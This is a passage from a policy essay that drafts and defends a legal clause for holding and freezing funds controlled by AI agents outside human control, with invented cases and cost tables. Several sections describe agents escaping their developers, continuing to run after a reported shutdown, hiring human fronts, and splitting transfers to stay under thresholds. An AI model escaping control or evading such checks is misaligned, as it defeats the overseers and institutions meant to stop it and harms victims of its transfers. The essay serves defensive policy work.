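5. If the holder can block the system while still accepting instructions from people entitled to the funds, the order must do only that.
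6. An order ends when a responsible person shows control, when a condition in paragraph 1 stops being true, or when its time runs out.
7. A "responsible person" is a developer, operator or account owner with a right to direct the system. They show control by stopping it in a way that the institute or the holder can check from its own records. A holder's obedience to an order does not count as control.

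### Why the clause uses these words

The institute can identify a system by the logins, keys and addresses it uses. It does not need to know which model is behind a payment, so the clause has no computing threshold like those in SB 53 and H.R. 9917. The institute must, however, name the accounts, which Canada's 2022 order did not do. The CLARITY Act has a similar rule for holds that an agency requests. According to Croke Fairchild's *CLARITY* (2026), a law firm's analysis, a request must identify a specific wallet, address, account or transaction rather than a whole category.

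The wording about someone acting on the system's instructions is adapted from the *Terrorist Asset-Freezing etc. Act 2010*, which covered anyone acting "on behalf of or at the direction of" a person involved in terrorism.

Paragraph 1(d) turns the most practical phrase in the EU's Code of Practice, the ability to "shut down a model", into a demand with a deadline. The test is about present control, so a company that never monitored its agent can't argue that it had no control to lose. In July 2026, OpenAI could have stopped its agents but did not know they were attacking anyone. A demand would have helped, but only once somebody knew to send it to OpenAI. The responsible person has to show control in a way others can check, because OpenAI found another version of its research model running after staff had reported shutting that work down.

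The final sentence of paragraph 7 deals with the argument that a system is still under somebody's control if a bank can hold its money. Without that sentence, every successful hold would remove its own legal basis.

Paragraph 1(b) gives permission more weight than ownership because some AI-controlled funds may have no clear owner. The clause counts financial loss, as California's bill did in July 2025, but adds a minimum of $1 million. No data support that specific figure. The minimum applies to the total, so 30 thefts by one agent count together. The words "tried to move" let a bank act on an instruction in its payment queue, before the first $1 million has gone.

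The alternative to the $1 million threshold is based on risk, but it requires an actual offer of payment, such as a bounty for hacking a company, so an official would not have to predict a catastrophe.

The clause also avoids adding one uncertainty to another. Under paragraph 3, the institute must suspect that an AI system *has* moved money or tried to, not that it might. By contrast, a British order of 2006 let the Treasury act on reasonable grounds for suspecting that someone "is or may be" involved in terrorism. *First Report on the Operation of the Terrorist Asset-Freezing etc. Act 2010* (Anderson, 2011) recounts that a judge called this "a bridge too far".

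Paragraph 2(a) reverses NC12, which covered AI systems that people were deliberately misusing. Paragraph 2(d) follows from the attack on Hugging Face, which began inside a test but went beyond it. The duty to preserve logs comes from the U.S. House of Representatives draft of the AI Kill Switch Act. That draft also lets the Secretary suspend a single user instead of shutting down a whole system, and paragraph 5 applies the same idea to a bank account. The 24-hour limit comes from Dodd-Frank, but with the opposite default, so the money is released if no judge has ruled by then.

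### Five invented cases

| Facts | Hold? | Freeze? | Deciding word |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fund's trading program breaks its $5 million loss limit at 10:00 and has lost $60 million by 10:25. The institute calls at 10:30. The fund answers at once and cuts off the program at 10:38. | No | No | "Correcting" |
| A fraudster has an agent empty 300 pensioners' accounts. It moves $12 million between 14:00 and 16:00. | Possibly | No | "Directing" |
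| An agent copies itself out of its developer's systems at 02:00 with $40 million in stablecoins, which it raised by selling a memecoin. The developer withdraws its permission to spend at 02:20. By 06:00 the agent has spent $3 million on servers. The institute demands proof of control at 06:30, and nobody has provided it by 10:30. | Yes | Yes | "Permission" |
| The same agent pays a student $500 to keep the remaining $37 million in an account in his name. At 11:00 the next day, he sends $8 million where the agent tells him to. | Yes | Yes, with proof of the agent's role | "Instructions" |
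| A protest group's agent pays for food and bail from $3 million in donations, under rules its members approved. The institute demands proof of control, and the group ignores it for two days. | No | No | "Permission" |

The trading program has lost far more than $1 million. It has also broken a limit that people set for it, so the exclusion for trading within limits doesn't apply. The exclusion for faults does apply, because someone answered and was correcting the problem. If nobody had answered until noon, the institute could have ordered a hold at 10:30. Freezing the whole account might then have increased the loss, since the fund's staff could not have sold what the program had bought. Paragraph 5 would let them keep trading if the fund's broker could block the program separately.

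For the fraudster, the result depends on what officials know. At 16:10 they may see only a series of very fast transfers, which are as consistent with fraud as with a runaway agent. That shouldn't be enough for reasonable suspicion that no one is directing the agent. If the institute ordered a hold anyway, it would have to lift the order once it found the fraudster, and the police would have at most 24 hours to get an ordinary freezing order. The result would change if the police arrested him and the agent carried on stealing, because no one would then be directing it.

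The clause was written for situations like the $40 million case. As in the earlier memecoin example, there may be no theft and no foreign owner for IEEPA to apply to. But the agent moved $3 million after its developer had withdrawn permission. The judge would also have evidence from sources other than the developer, since the cloud company could confirm the server payments and the issuer could confirm which wallet sent them.

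The order may still come too late. If the agent had swapped its stablecoins for bitcoin at 02:05, there would be no holder to receive an order at 06:30. If the issuer did block the tokens, a court would have up to 28 days to start deciding who should get them. *Law Enforcement Provisions*, a summary of the Senate version of the CLARITY Act from Senator Lummis's office, describes a requirement for issuers to issue replacement stablecoins in response to some lawful orders. That would let a court return the money without the agent's key.

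The usual definition of AI-controlled funds would not cover the student's account, because a person approves each transfer. Without the words about instructions, the agent could avoid the freeze by paying the student $500. The student could claim that he was an investor taking an AI system's advice. The judge would need messages, the $500 fee or records of where the money came from to reject that claim. If the student changed his mind and gave the institute the only password, the agent could no longer move the money and the freeze would end. An ordinary court would then decide what happens to the $29 million still in his account, and the claimants would need to apply quickly.

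The protest group fails to show control, and it may have built its treasury so that nobody can stop it. Neither fact is enough to trigger a freeze, because the group's members permitted the payments. An official could look for a disgruntled member who says he has withdrawn his consent, but the group's rules determine whether one member can do that. If the agent sent $4,000 to the wrong caterer, the sum would be far too small to trigger a freeze.

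Adding the word "lawful" before "permission" would change this result. Canada's 2022 emergency regulations banned support for certain protests, including bringing food to protesters. A government that did the same could argue that no one had *lawful* permission to spend the donations, and then freeze the rest. The clause therefore depends only on whether the people entitled to decide had agreed to the payments, and leaves illegal payments to criminal law.

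The CLARITY Act's trigger would produce almost the opposite results. An exchange could hold the protest group's money for up to 30 days if it reasonably believed that a payment related to a breach of any state or federal law, which might include a minor public order offence. But it might have no grounds to hold the runaway agent's money if the memecoin sale and server rentals were legal.

### Objections to a precise trigger

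An agent that can read the statute can stop at $990,000. It could also move $45 million by having 50 copies of itself transfer $900,000 each. The clause adds up transfers by "the system", so the institute would have to show that the copies are one system, for instance because they share keys or send each other money. That may be difficult in the first few hours. The threshold can't be kept secret, because account holders and judges have to know what the law is. But if a single agent keeps its unauthorised transfers below $1 million in total to avoid a freeze, the law has still limited the loss to $1 million.

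Hiring a front is harder to deal with, because an agent could pay a chain of people, each of whom knows only the next. The words about instructions cover the last person in the chain if investigators can trace the orders back. The *Terrorist Asset-Freezing etc. Act 2010* also made it an offence to intentionally take part in activities knowing that their purpose or effect was to get round a freeze. A similar offence might deter the student, who can go to prison, but not the agent. It should require knowledge, as the British offence did, or it would catch a student who thought he was working for an ordinary company.

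A precise rule can also go out of date. This is a serious problem for definitions based on computing power, because more efficient training can put dangerous abilities into models below the threshold. SB 53 provides for a yearly review of its definition of a frontier model. In AGORA's copy of the act, the reviewers must consider whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered. That would also be a good test for any change to a freezing law. H.R. 9917 leaves yearly updates to the Secretary, which would be a mistake for a freeze because the official who uses the power could widen it.

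The draft clause should go out of date more slowly, since it depends on payments, permission and the ability to stop a system. The $1 million and the four hours would need adjusting. So might the idea of a person directing an agent, if companies come to rely on agents that mostly take instructions from other agents. The legislature could require itself to vote on the whole clause again after three years. Anderson, then the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, thought that even a one-year limit on individual freezes "should serve to concentrate minds" and may have helped to end some of them.

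The most important objection is that a broad standard lets officials act in time. An official who can freeze funds in any "serious AI incident" does not have to wait for an agent to try to move money. The clause has a gap here. If an agent escaped with $5 million that its developer had given it for an experiment, and then did nothing for a week, no condition about moving assets would be met, even though the danger would be obvious. The institute could prepare an order and ask the issuer to watch the wallet, but it would depend on the issuer noticing the first transfer quickly.

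Allowing a freeze on any escaped agent's money would close this gap and cover some real emergencies. But an official would have to decide what counts as an escape, and an agent that a customer had moved to a different cloud provider might qualify. In most other cases, how quickly an order can be issued depends on who has to approve it and how much proof they need. Paragraph 3 allows the institute to act on suspicion, without a judge, before the four-hour deadline has passed.

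A little evidence suggests that a freezing power can remain useful under a stricter standard of proof. In 2010 Britain raised the standard for its longer terrorist asset freezes from suspicion to belief. Anderson read the files on all 38 people and groups that the Treasury had designated by September 2011. Two individuals and two organisations had come off the list because of the changes, but nobody suggested to him that this had endangered the public. He suspected that the balance of probabilities would have worked as well. But these freezes were a much easier test than an agent that can move $40 million overnight. The Treasury made no new designations in the nine months he reviewed, and the British and EU lists together froze only about £100,000 in the UK.

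### A short hold, then a longer freeze

The two-step design follows the British law, which also barred a second short freeze of the same person on substantially the same evidence. Without that rule, the institute could order a new 24-hour hold every day and never go to a judge.

Under the CLARITY Act, a law enforcement agency can extend a hold from 30 days to 180 with a written request, and the standard of proof stays at reasonable suspicion. Croke Fairchild describes the hold as a bridge to court proceedings, but 180 days is a long time for a business to wait for its money. Stablecoin issuers freeze funds at the request of police without a court order, which Mondaq calls a departure from the traditional seizure process.

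Parliament considered and rejected a requirement that a judge approve every terrorist asset freeze in advance. According to Anderson, ministers or officials also made the first decision in Australia, New Zealand, Canada, the United States and Germany, while Ireland and France used courts. *Improving the Terrorist Finance Sanctions Process* (2010) proposed that a court of federal judges approve US listings in one of three categories, depending on the strength of the evidence. The draft clause uses a similar scale, but to set the length of the freeze, and makes a judge the second certifier.

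The invented figures from earlier sections give a rough idea of the costs. One test flags 95 real cases and 999 false alarms, and adding a second, independent test reduces these to about 90 and 10. A mistaken hold costs $200,000 if it lasts a few hours and $5 million if it lasts a week, while a justified order saves $10 million.

| Design | Innocent holders affected | Cost to them | Loss prevented |
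|---|---|---|---|
| One week after one positive test | 999 | $5 billion | $950 million |
| One week, but only after two positive tests | 10 | $50 million | $900 million at most; little if the money moves before the second test |
| Hold after one test, week after two | 999 held, of whom 10 frozen | $250 million | $900 million |
| The same, but a tenth of the false alarms come from faulty logs that both tests use | 999 held, of whom 109 frozen | $745 million | $900 million |

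On these figures, the two-step design is much better than a week-long freeze on weak evidence, and it protects the money while officials look for stronger evidence. But its cost to innocent holders would roughly triple if a tenth of the false alarms came from shared log faults, and would reach about $2.7 billion, three times the loss prevented, if half did. Requiring evidence from outside the developer therefore matters at least as much as requiring a second certifier.

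More than nine in ten of the holds in this example would affect innocent people. The $200,000 estimate also assumes that they can clear themselves within hours. Large companies with staff on call probably could, but a small charity whose treasurer was on a flight might need a full day. A legislature could reduce mistaken holds by allowing them only where an operator, bank or victim had reported a problem, and not on an automated alert alone.

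A long freeze can also burden a household in ways that averages don't show. At the end of the period Anderson reviewed, five designated people were at liberty in Britain, two of whom had never been convicted. They had to seek approval and account for every item of expenditure, which he said could feel like punishment to them and their families. The Treasury could license particular payments, and a clause on AI-controlled funds should let a judge do the same for wages, rent and medical bills. A person would have to approve each payment, so that the agent could not use the exception.

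Somebody also has to pay for mistakes. Under the CLARITY Act, customers could not sue an exchange over a mistaken hold if it had acted in good faith and followed the rules, so they would bear the loss. It is reasonable to protect a holder that follows the institute's order, because the holder has no choice. The state should compensate the customer, and a court could set the sum, as Sobel (2026) proposed for some shutdowns in NC12. In the example, compensation would cost about $200 million for the holds and $50 million for the freezes. The money should come from general taxation, since an institute that had to pay from its own budget might hesitate when an agent really was emptying an account.
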